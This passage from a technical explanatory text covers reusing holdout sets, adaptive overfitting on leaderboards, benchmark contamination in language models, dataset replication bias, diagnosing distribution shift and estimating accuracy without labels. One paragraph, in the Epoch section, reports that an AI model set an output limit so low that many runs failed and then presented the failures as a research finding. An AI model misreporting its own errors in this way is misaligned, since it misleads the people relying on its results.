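where Φ is the cumulative normal probability. With 10,000 cases, this is 60% after 1,000 submissions and 79% after 10,000, although the contestant has never looked at a single input and the real accuracy is 50%. Each score reveals a little about the labels, and the vote adds these fragments together. According to *The Generic Holdout*, a dataset of n examples can support a number of queries exponential in n if nobody adapts to the answers, but only linear in n under naive adaptive use.

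Ordinary analysis can produce the same result without any intent to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 input variables of pure noise. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. A simple classifier then combined the 500 kept variables with the strongest training correlations.

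The classifier scored more than 63% on both the training set and the held-out set, but 50% on fresh data. About 5% of the 10,000 noise variables, or roughly 500, pass the analyst's check by chance. Their correlations on the held-out set average about 1.5 standard deviations, so a classifier that adds up 500 of these variables has an accuracy there of Φ(1.5 × √500 / √10,000), or about 63%. Because the training and held-out scores agreed, comparing them would not have revealed the drop on fresh data.

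### A holdout that can be reused

Dwork and colleagues proposed placing an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm compares its average on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the algorithm returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the held-out average is close to it. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the held-out average plus noise, which uses up part of a fixed budget.

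The proof uses differential privacy, a kind of stability in which no single example can noticeably change the distribution of the answers. Unlike most notions of stability, it still holds after a long series of analyses that depend on each other. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than roughly the square of that size.

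In the noise experiment, Thresholdout reported accuracy close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables carried a weak signal that allowed an accuracy of at most about 61%, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The reported accuracy can be off by as much as the threshold, which was 4 points. The experiments support the method, but the theorem does not strictly cover them because the threshold and noise were smaller than the proof requires.

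*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) recommends a variant called the Ladder for competitions. The Ladder publishes a contestant's new score only if it clearly beats their previous best, and otherwise repeats that previous best. The random-guess contestant would learn almost nothing, because that attack depends on tiny differences between mediocre scores.

### How often reuse does harm

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a natural experiment. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test data throughout a competition, while a private part, used once, determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores across more than a hundred competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting", which surprised many researchers. *AI Competitions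 Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the public scores as a remarkably good guide to the private ranking.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) takes a less favourable view and shows competitions in which public and private scores diverged widely. It selected the competitions with the largest average differences, so these examples show that large gaps occur but not that they are common. A gap can also arise because the two sets of test cases differ.

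Contestants rarely behave like the one who submits random guesses. They need models that also do well on the training data, which rules out most ways of fitting the test labels. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes that overfitting to the test set is also limited because competing models tend to make the same predictions. Two such models have nearly the same sampling error on a test set, so trying both is only slightly more likely to produce a lucky score than trying one. The union bound is pessimistic for similar rules for the same reason.

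Small test sets still require caution because repeated scoring can leak information about them. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition based on puzzles with coloured grids, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites this as a slow leak of information that the organisers acknowledged. If the tasks had yes-or-no labels, that many scores would reveal nearly the whole answer key. An ARC answer is a whole grid, so a random guess almost always fails and reveals very little, but contestants can still learn which of their working methods suit those 100 tasks.

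### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Researchers had reused the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for about a decade when Recht and colleagues built replacements. They drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the larger collection that supplied the originals. For ImageNet they took 10,000 images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, uploaded in a similar period, and asked paid annotators to check the labels using nearly the same instructions. These are some of the accuracies they measured:

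| Model | Original test images | New test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, method without a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The drops varied more on CIFAR-10, from 3 to 15 points, than on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed on either. Each extra point of accuracy on the original images corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The newest models generally lost less accuracy than older ones. If reuse of the original test images had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because developers had tuned them after years of published scores.

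A simple model with no overfitting reproduces this pattern. In it, images vary in difficulty with mean μ and variance σ², and a network with skill s has accuracy Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). With σ² = 1, raising the mean difficulty by 0.5 lowers accuracy from 80% to 69% for one network and from 60% to 46% for another. Every network gets worse, the weaker one loses more, and the order stays the same. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the established cause. They also concede that reuse might have lowered every network's accuracy by about the same number of points, which their comparison couldn't detect.

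Their preferred explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. For each image they recorded its selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that it showed the labelled object, and they built three ImageNet test sets:

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
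| At least 70% for every image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest available | 93% | +2.1 points |

The original images averaged 71%. On this measure, the matched set should have been no harder than the original, so the drop of nearly 12 points in accuracy remained unexplained. All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures from the same source, yet accuracy varies by 14 points between them.

### A bias in the matching

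Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was biased. Only about ten annotators judged each image, so its measured frequency was noisy. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images for quality, but the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with more poor images. A candidate with a measured frequency of 75% was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same measurement to be a poorer image that had scored too high by chance. A high proxy score overstates true value for the same reason.

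In a simplified model, true frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. When n annotators judge each image, a share (α + β)/(n + α + β) of the matched set still follows the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and ten annotators, that share is 29%. Adding annotators reduces the share, but it stays above zero for any finite number of them.

The original measurements could not reveal the problem because they used the same votes to choose the images and to check the match. Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 annotators per image. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. After they corrected for the bias, the accuracy drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

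Both teams therefore attribute most of the drop to image selection, but they disagree about what it implies for the networks. Recht and colleagues took it as a sign that classifiers are fragile even when researchers carefully repeat the collection process, whereas Engstrom and colleagues trace most of it to an error in the repetition. The correction seems convincing because it uses new votes and explains why the old ones looked balanced. If it is right, reuse of the test set and any other differences would together account for the remaining 3.6 points.

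### Benchmarks that language models have already seen

Language models train on text from much of the public internet, which includes many benchmark questions and their answers. This form of leakage, called contamination, is hard for developers to trace because of its scale. One way to detect it is to write new questions of the same kind and compare scores on the two sets.

Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues wrote GSM1k for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). It contains about 1,200 word problems designed to match GSM8k, a widely used set from 2021, in style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and some families of models lost accuracy at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k questions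 tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that partial memorisation was one cause.

Small differences in such comparisons mean little, because chance alone could produce a difference of more than 2 percentage points between two sets of this size for a model that is right 90% of the time. The sets must also be equally hard, and the ImageNet replication shows how easily an attempt to match difficulty can fail.

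A later project, *MathArena* (Balunović and colleagues, 2025), tested models on mathematics competitions soon after the organisers published the problems, instead of writing imitation problems. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition. But each edition has only 30 problems, so a model's score from a single attempt at one edition has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

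Testing a model on new questions of the same kind can't detect every way of preparing for a benchmark. If a developer trains a model on thousands of invented problems that resemble GSM8k, the model will do well on both GSM8k and GSM1k. Both test sets correctly measure its real skill at such problems, but they don't measure whether it is any better at the work its users need.

### A test set repeats the choices behind the training set

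Even a fresh test set estimates risk only for the distribution and label that produced it. If the newcomer tests the papaya rule on more fruit from the same market, judged by the same taster, the measured error will be close to 5%, even though the rule is wrong about 20% of the next island's papayas by the newcomer's own standard. A test on new insurance claims would not have revealed the bias in the health-care software, because the label would still be cost.

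Benchmarks for language models have the same two gaps. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Epoch AI, the research group that employs them, therefore gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. A model's score is the share of that standard's requirements it meets.

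In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or returned every piece of work behind that average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check that only confirmed the experiment ran and produced a report could have missed the mistake.

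Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others all fell short of the employee standard. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so even the highest benchmark scores did not mean a model could do this work unaided.

Hand-graded tests have their own weaknesses. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used only 11 tasks. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin with 11 independent tasks is 0.41. Real scores probably vary less than this worst case allows, but an average over so few tasks is weak evidence of how a model would do at another employer. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, so the average describes the work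 that models still do poorly, not the whole job. Adding tasks from Epoch's actual work would reduce both problems, while adding benchmark questions would make the index more precise without making it a better measure of that work.

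## How to find which gap causes a loss in performance

When a model performs worse in use than its developers expected, they might collect more data, change the label or retrain on recent cases. Each of these addresses a different gap, so the developers first need to know which gap caused the loss. Four comparisons narrow it down, and each keeps the trained model fixed while changing one thing about the cases or the scoring.

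### Four comparisons in order

Diagnosis starts by comparing the model's error on its training examples with its error on fresh labelled cases from the same source. A large difference indicates a sampling gap. If the two errors are close but both high, the cause is a restricted model class, uninformative inputs, noisy labels, or a failure of the optimiser or surrogate loss. If both are low, something else is causing the poor performance in use.

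The next step is to score a random sample from the training source on the intended outcome. The newcomer could taste 400 papayas from the home market that the taster has already judged. If the rule is wrong on 5% by the taster's verdict and 12% by the newcomer's, the objective gap is 7 points, and the margin of error on the 12% is about 3 points. The sample has to be random because tasting only the papayas that the rule calls tasty would miss every good one it rejects. The newcomer should do this at home before doing it on the next island. An audit on the island alone would give the 20% error rate that matters, but wouldn't show how much of the rise came from the change of judge and how much from the change of fruit.

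An average over the whole audit can hide differences between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health-care software by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score. When the intended outcome takes years to appear, the audit has to use older cases or a proxy that is closer to that outcome than the training label is. Obermeyer and colleagues used such a proxy, the number of chronic conditions each patient had.

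The next step is to compare the training inputs with the inputs the model receives in use. This needs no labels, so developers can do it as soon as people start using the model. A difference shows that the population or the way of recording it has changed, but not that the change lowers performance.

The last step is to compare outcomes at matched inputs, which requires labelled cases from use. If the model errs more often than before on cases with the same inputs, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

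### Dividing a rise in error

These invented figures are for a model that handles easy and hard cases. The errors in the training column are measured on held-out cases, because measuring them on the training examples would mix a sampling gap into the comparison.

| Kind of case | Share in training | Share in use | Error in training | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
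| Hard | 20% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 9% | 20% |

Changing the mix first, while keeping the old error rates, raises the overall error to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%, which accounts for 6 of the 11 added points. Raising the error on hard cases from 25% to 35% adds the other 5. Those 5 points come from a changed relation, because the model still gives the same predictions for the same inputs.

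As with the papayas, the reverse order is equally valid but gives a different split. With the old mix and the new errors, the overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11%, so the changed relation adds 2 points and the changed mix adds 9. Of these 11 points, 3 (30% × 10 points) exist only because hard cases became both more common and harder. The order of the steps determines which cause those 3 points are attributed to.

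The calculation also needs inputs that occur in both datasets. If the training data had included no hard cases, nobody would know the model's 25% error rate on them under the old relation, and no method could separate the two causes.

Coarse matching can also mislead. "Hard" may cover several kinds of case, and if the hardest kind became more common, the error on hard cases would rise with no change in the relation. The comparison also needs many labels. With 200 labelled cases from use, about 100 are hard, and the 35% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is barely small enough to distinguish it from 25%.

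### Telling the two datasets apart

Real inputs have too many values to compare one by one, so the usual tool is a domain classifier like the one for the two papaya markets, trained on equal numbers of cases from each dataset. If its only input is whether a case is easy or hard, its best rule is to label easy cases "training" and hard ones "use", which is right 65% of the time. On 1,000 held-out cases, a classifier no better than chance would usually score within about 3 points of 50%, so a score of 65% is clear evidence of a shift. A score near 50% is weaker evidence of no shift, since a better classifier might find a difference.

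A domain classifier's accuracy at telling the two datasets apart is a poor measure of how much a shift harms the model. A change in an input that the model ignores can make the datasets perfectly distinguishable without affecting the model's predictions, while a change in the relation between inputs and labels can make those predictions much less accurate and leave the domain classifier at 50%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same observed shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the system that prepares the model's inputs. For example, if a hospital's software starts to send temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the model receives much higher numbers even though the patients have not changed.

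Leest and colleagues reproduce the observed changes on older data with known labels, treating the two mechanisms separately. They use this to estimate current performance and how much performance would recover if the fault were repaired. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the mechanisms generally improved both estimates.

### Estimating a change in the labels

If developers believe that only the proportions of the labels have changed, they can estimate the new proportions without any new labels. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients who have flu and 10% of those who don't, according to its confusion matrix, the table of predicted against actual labels on held-out data. In use it flags 24% of patients. If a share π of patients now have flu, then

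0.24 = 0.80 · π + 0.10 · (1 − π)

which gives π = 20%. The classifier misses a fifth of the flu cases and wrongly flags a tenth of the others, so its error rate is now 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%. With more labels there is one such equation per label, and the equations have a single solution only if the confusion matrix is invertible. A classifier that flagged both groups at the same rate would provide no information about π.

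This method works only under label shift. Suppose instead that 5% of patients have flu, and a new virus with similar symptoms leads the classifier to flag 21% of patients without flu. The classifier again flags 24% of all patients, so the estimate of π is still 20%, but the error rate is 21%. An estimate below 0% or above 100% would show that the label shift assumption is false, unless sampling error explained it, but 20% is a plausible value.

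### A decomposition on shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance without choosing between the two orders. They compare the old and new relations on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets. If p and q are the densities of the inputs in training and in use, then

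s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at input x under the old and the new relation. The rise in loss from P to Q is then the sum of three terms:

(E_S[R_P(x)] − E_P[R_P(x)])  (familiar inputs that are harder than average)

\+ (E_S[R_Q(x)] − E_S[R_P(x)])  (changed relation)

\+ (E_Q[R_Q(x)] − E_S[R_Q(x)])  (inputs less common in training than in use)

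In the example with easy and hard cases, S is 68% easy and 32% hard, and the three terms are 2.3, 3.2 and 5.5 points. The changed relation accounts for 3.2 points, which lies between the 2 and 5 points from the simpler calculations. A different S would change these figures, although Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice. They also warn that the boundary between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary.

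With equal numbers of cases from each dataset, the weight for each training case is the domain classifier's probability that it came from use, and the weight for each case from use is the probability that it came from training. The weighted average losses then estimate E_S[R_P(x)] and E_S[R_Q(x)]. These weights never exceed 1, whereas ordinary importance weights can grow without limit when an input is rare in training.

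Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, where they had created each drop themselves and so knew its cause. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia but withheld education, which differs between the states and affects employment. The model had an accuracy of 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed much of the drop to the changed-relation term. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training cases from Maryland.

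In one experiment, a model trained on people aged 25 or under was tested on the general population. Most of the drop in accuracy came from inputs that were less common in training, and collecting data from people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data covered all ages but included too many young people, more of the drop came from familiar inputs, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

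The same calculation works with a network's internal features in place of x. For satellite images, Cai and colleagues compared ERM with a method that trains the features to look alike in training and in use. The method reduced the loss from shifted features, but the relation between features and labels changed much more than under ERM, so it did no better overall. Zhao and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of trade-off. Using the label y in place of x turns the calculation into a test for label shift.

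### Which shifts dominate in tables of data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. Their benchmark, WhyShift, includes 169 pairs of places or years between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The paper gives both 80% and 87% as the share of these pairs in which a changed relation accounted for most of the drop. Both figures describe only damaging shifts, because the count leaves out pairs with small drops.

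Liu and colleagues suggest that tables often lack variables that affect the outcome and whose distribution differs between places, such as local economic conditions. A photograph, by contrast, usually contains nearly everything needed to label it. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets and contrasted it with image data, where changes in the inputs dominate.

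In one WhyShift case, a diagnosis led to a remedy. A model trained in California to predict whether people earned over $50,000 lost about 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, mostly because the relation between inputs and income was different there. To see where the relation differed most, Liu and colleagues fitted one model to each place on the shared inputs and looked for people on whom the two models disagreed. These were largely college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. The researchers guessed that language mattered in such jobs and added census data on how well people spoke English, which cut the drop to about 2 points. The new input made no significant difference in South Dakota, so it fixed a particular shift instead of making the model more robust in general.

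Robust training methods helped much less. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025) compared 45 methods on 172 pairs and found the robust ones no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its settings mattered more than the set of distributions the robust methods guarded against.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labels from deployment are often late or expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from inputs alone. One approach builds on a finding by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, that accuracy on the original distribution strongly predicts accuracy on a shifted one across many architectures and training settings. The relation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a dataset of tissue images. Where it holds, the model that is most accurate on the original distribution is also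 likely to be most accurate after the shift. However, fitting this relation requires labels from the shifted data.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, get round this by measuring how often pairs of networks make the same prediction, which needs no labels. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same one. Both scores first go through the inverse of the cumulative normal function Φ, which straightens the relation. On one set of new CIFAR-10 images, the line for agreement was

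Φ⁻¹(agreement on new images) = 0.857 · Φ⁻¹(agreement on old images) − 0.205

For a network that is right on 95% of the old images, the line fitted to agreement scores gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6% on the new ones, and the line fitted to actual accuracies gives 87.9%. If the agreement scores do not fall near a line, developers have a warning that the estimate is unreliable. The two lines matched only for neural networks, and the full method needs at least three networks, which can be saved copies from a single training run.

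Another approach estimates the error rate from the model's confidence. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. If the model errs on 9% of held-out cases, 9% of them fall below the threshold. If 15% of the cases in use fall below it, the estimated error rate in use is 15%.

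Baek and colleagues compared the two approaches. These are the average differences between estimated and actual accuracy, in percentage points:

| Shifted data | Agreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| New ImageNet images | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife photographs | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The accuracies did not follow a line in the last two rows. Garg and colleagues found a similar contrast in their own tests. The threshold method's accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 points on natural shifts from ImageNet, but by 6.6 to 18.3 points when the test images came from subcategories absent from training. Its estimates were still better than those of the other methods they tried, including the simplest, which uses the model's average confidence as the estimate.

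More recent work has not removed the problem. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), methods that rely only on the outputs of the model under test become less reliable under shift, because its predictions are then biased. To address this, the paper also uses a large pretrained model. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the label proportions from training as a reference, instead of the labels the detector predicts in deployment. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, which is precise enough to detect a collapse in performance but might not distinguish an error rate of 9% from one of 15%.

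### Why each estimate needs an assumption

No label-free method can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If every outcome switched to its opposite, a binary classifier with a 5% error rate would then have a 95% error rate, but its predictions, confidence scores and agreement with other models would stay the same.

Garg and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the whole training distribution and the exact distribution of inputs in use can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in use only if their assumptions allow just one relation between inputs and labels in use. Assuming covariate shift is enough if every input in use also occurs in training, and so is assuming label shift. But the two assumptions can give different error rates for the same data, so no single method is right under both. For the flu classifier, a flagged share of 24% fits an error rate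 of 12% or 21%, depending on what changed.

In the example with easy and hard cases, a label-free method that corrected perfectly for the mix would predict an error rate of 15% instead of the real 20%, because it would miss the 5 points that come from the changed relation. This is a serious weakness for tabular data, where such changes cause most of the large drops. Liu and colleagues found that source and target accuracies fit a line poorly when the relation changed. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, the line explained only 19% of the variation in target accuracy, compared with 84% for an artificial shift in age.

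The line can even slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes networks trained on images with many wrong labels and a misleading feature. The networks with higher accuracy on the training distribution had lower accuracy on the shifted one, so choosing by the ordinary test score would have picked the network that did worst on the shifted distribution. On satellite images, stopping training before the networks fitted every wrong label restored the upward slope.

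Labelling a small random sample of cases from deployment avoids these assumptions. A sample of 400 cases estimates an error rate of 20% to within about 4 points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

### Choosing a remedy

Each diagnosis supports some remedies and rules out others:

| Finding | Remedy it supports | Remedy it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh error is well above training error and falls as data grows | More data from the same source, or regularisation | Importance weights, which reduce the effective sample size |
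| Training and fresh errors are close, and both are high | Better inputs, a richer class or a different loss | More data of the same kind |
| Error is low on the recorded label and high on the intended outcome | A new label or reward | More cases with the old label |
| Familiar inputs occur in a new mix | Weighting or resampling, if the model class is restricted | New labels for the old cases |
| Use includes inputs that training lacked | Labelled cases of the new kind | Weighting the old cases |
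| Outcomes differ at the same inputs | Recent labelled cases, or a missing input | Weighting the old cases by their inputs |
| The data feed has a fault | Repairing the feed | Retraining on the faulty values |

A model can make more errors on a new population even when no better model exists, because that population may contain more cases that are inherently unpredictable. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the old model with the best one trained on the target population. If the old model errs on 20% of cases there and the best one on 16%, the old model's error rate is 25% higher than the best model's, and retraining can remove at most 4 percentage points. When they split several popular benchmarks by sex and race, this excess was small, so a model trained on the largest group worked nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained on the smallest group itself.

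Even a few labels from the target data can help, both in choosing a model's settings and in training it. Liu and colleagues found that choosing settings by accuracy on target data substantially improved both robust methods and tree-based models. They also added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the California training data. These cases helped more when they were drawn from the group in which the relation between inputs and labels differed most than when they were drawn at random from the whole population.

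### Deciding where to collect data

If the diagnosis calls for new data, developers may have to choose between sources before they have seen any outcomes. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, propose a "data usefulness coefficient" for this choice. In the simplest case, with one current dataset and one candidate, it is

squared correlation of (target − current) with (new − current)

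where each difference is a list of differences between the average values of the inputs, on a common scale. If the datasets receive the best weights and the samples are large, adding the new one multiplies the excess risk by 1 minus the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.6 thus leaves 40% of the excess risk.

Suppose the target's averages on three inputs differ from the current data's by 2, 1 and −1, and the candidate's differ by 4, 2 and −2. The candidate is as far from the target as the current data are, but in the opposite direction, so an equal mix matches the target exactly and the coefficient is 1, ignoring sampling error. A candidate whose differences are 1, −1 and 1 has a coefficient of zero, because no mixture that includes it would be closer to the target. (The calculation treats the differences as having a mean of zero, and a real estimate needs many more than three inputs.)

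The coefficient can be computed without outcome data because it relies on a strong assumption. Zhang and Rothenhäusler model a shift as many small, independent random changes in how common different kinds of case are. These changes affect the inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes alike, so the size of the shift in the inputs predicts the size of the shift in the relation. A single large change in an unrecorded variable breaks this link. The difference in English proficiency between California and Puerto Rico may be such a change, since the recorded inputs needn't reflect its effect on income.

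The assumption was good enough to be useful when Zhang and Rothenhäusler used census data to predict incomes in California from 30 Californian cases and 1,000 from one other state. The coefficient was higher for New York and New Jersey than for Pennsylvania and Ohio, and states with higher coefficients tended to give lower errors. Their theorem concerns ERM with a smooth loss, but the experiments used random forests, so the ranking of sources is more reliable than the predicted size of the improvement. The estimates are also unstable in small samples, or when there are more candidate sources than inputs.

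### Checking a retrained model on the old cases

Retraining on new data can harm performance on the old population, which many developers still have to serve. A hospital that updates its model for new scanners may keep using the old ones. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, bound the change in risk on the old distribution P when a model trained on Q replaces one trained on P. The size of the change is at most the sum of four terms:

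- the sampling gap of the old model on P
- the sampling gap of the new model on Q
- the difference between the two models' training losses
- a shift penalty, which is at most the new model's sensitivity to its inputs times the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of inputs

One way to bound the difference in training losses is to split it into the effect of the new data on the old model and the average distance between the old and retrained models' outputs on the new data. A large distance between outputs suggests that retraining changed the model too much, and a large shift penalty suggests that the inputs have moved far from the old ones. The bound assumes covariate shift, so it gives no guarantee if the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

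The version of the bound that a developer can compute is not certified, because a certified bound requires the largest rate at which the loss can change with the input, which is intractable to compute for a deep network. Anjidani and colleagues instead use the 99th percentile of the rates they observe on held-out cases, and state that the guarantee holds only if this value is at least as large as the true maximum. A 99th percentile is normally smaller than the maximum, so the condition will usually fail. They also measure the distance between datasets in a network's feature space, with a scale factor set to 1 by default.

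TRACE is therefore better judged as a way to rank updates. On two artificial datasets, a simplified score had rank correlations with the true change of above 0.98 and above 0.75. In a more realistic test, Anjidani and colleagues took a model trained on photographs and fine-tuned it on sketches to produce 20 replacements. A score that adds the output distance and the shift penalty had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the harm on photographs. At one threshold, it separated the harmful updates from the others perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 (0.5 is chance). But a simple baseline, the model's highest predicted probability, reached 0.98, and 20 updates are too few to conclude much from the difference.

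The paper's other case study supports its interpretation less well. Anjidani and colleagues compared two ways of choosing paintings to label, and argue that one made the model unstable and so harmed its performance on photographs. After 250 labels, that method had the larger output distance (67 compared with 45) but the smaller change in risk (4.5 compared with 5.1). Their worked example with linear regression also contains a mistake. They state that the true change in risk grows in proportion to the shift, but in their equations it grows with the square, so the bound becomes relatively looser as the shift gets smaller. For small shifts in that example, the new model is slightly better on the old population, but a bound on the size of the change cannot show whether the model improved.

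A developer who still has labelled test cases from the old population can measure the change directly by running both models on them. TRACE is most useful when those labels are missing or out of date, or when the developer knows the update reduced performance and wants to know whether to adjust the data or the retraining.
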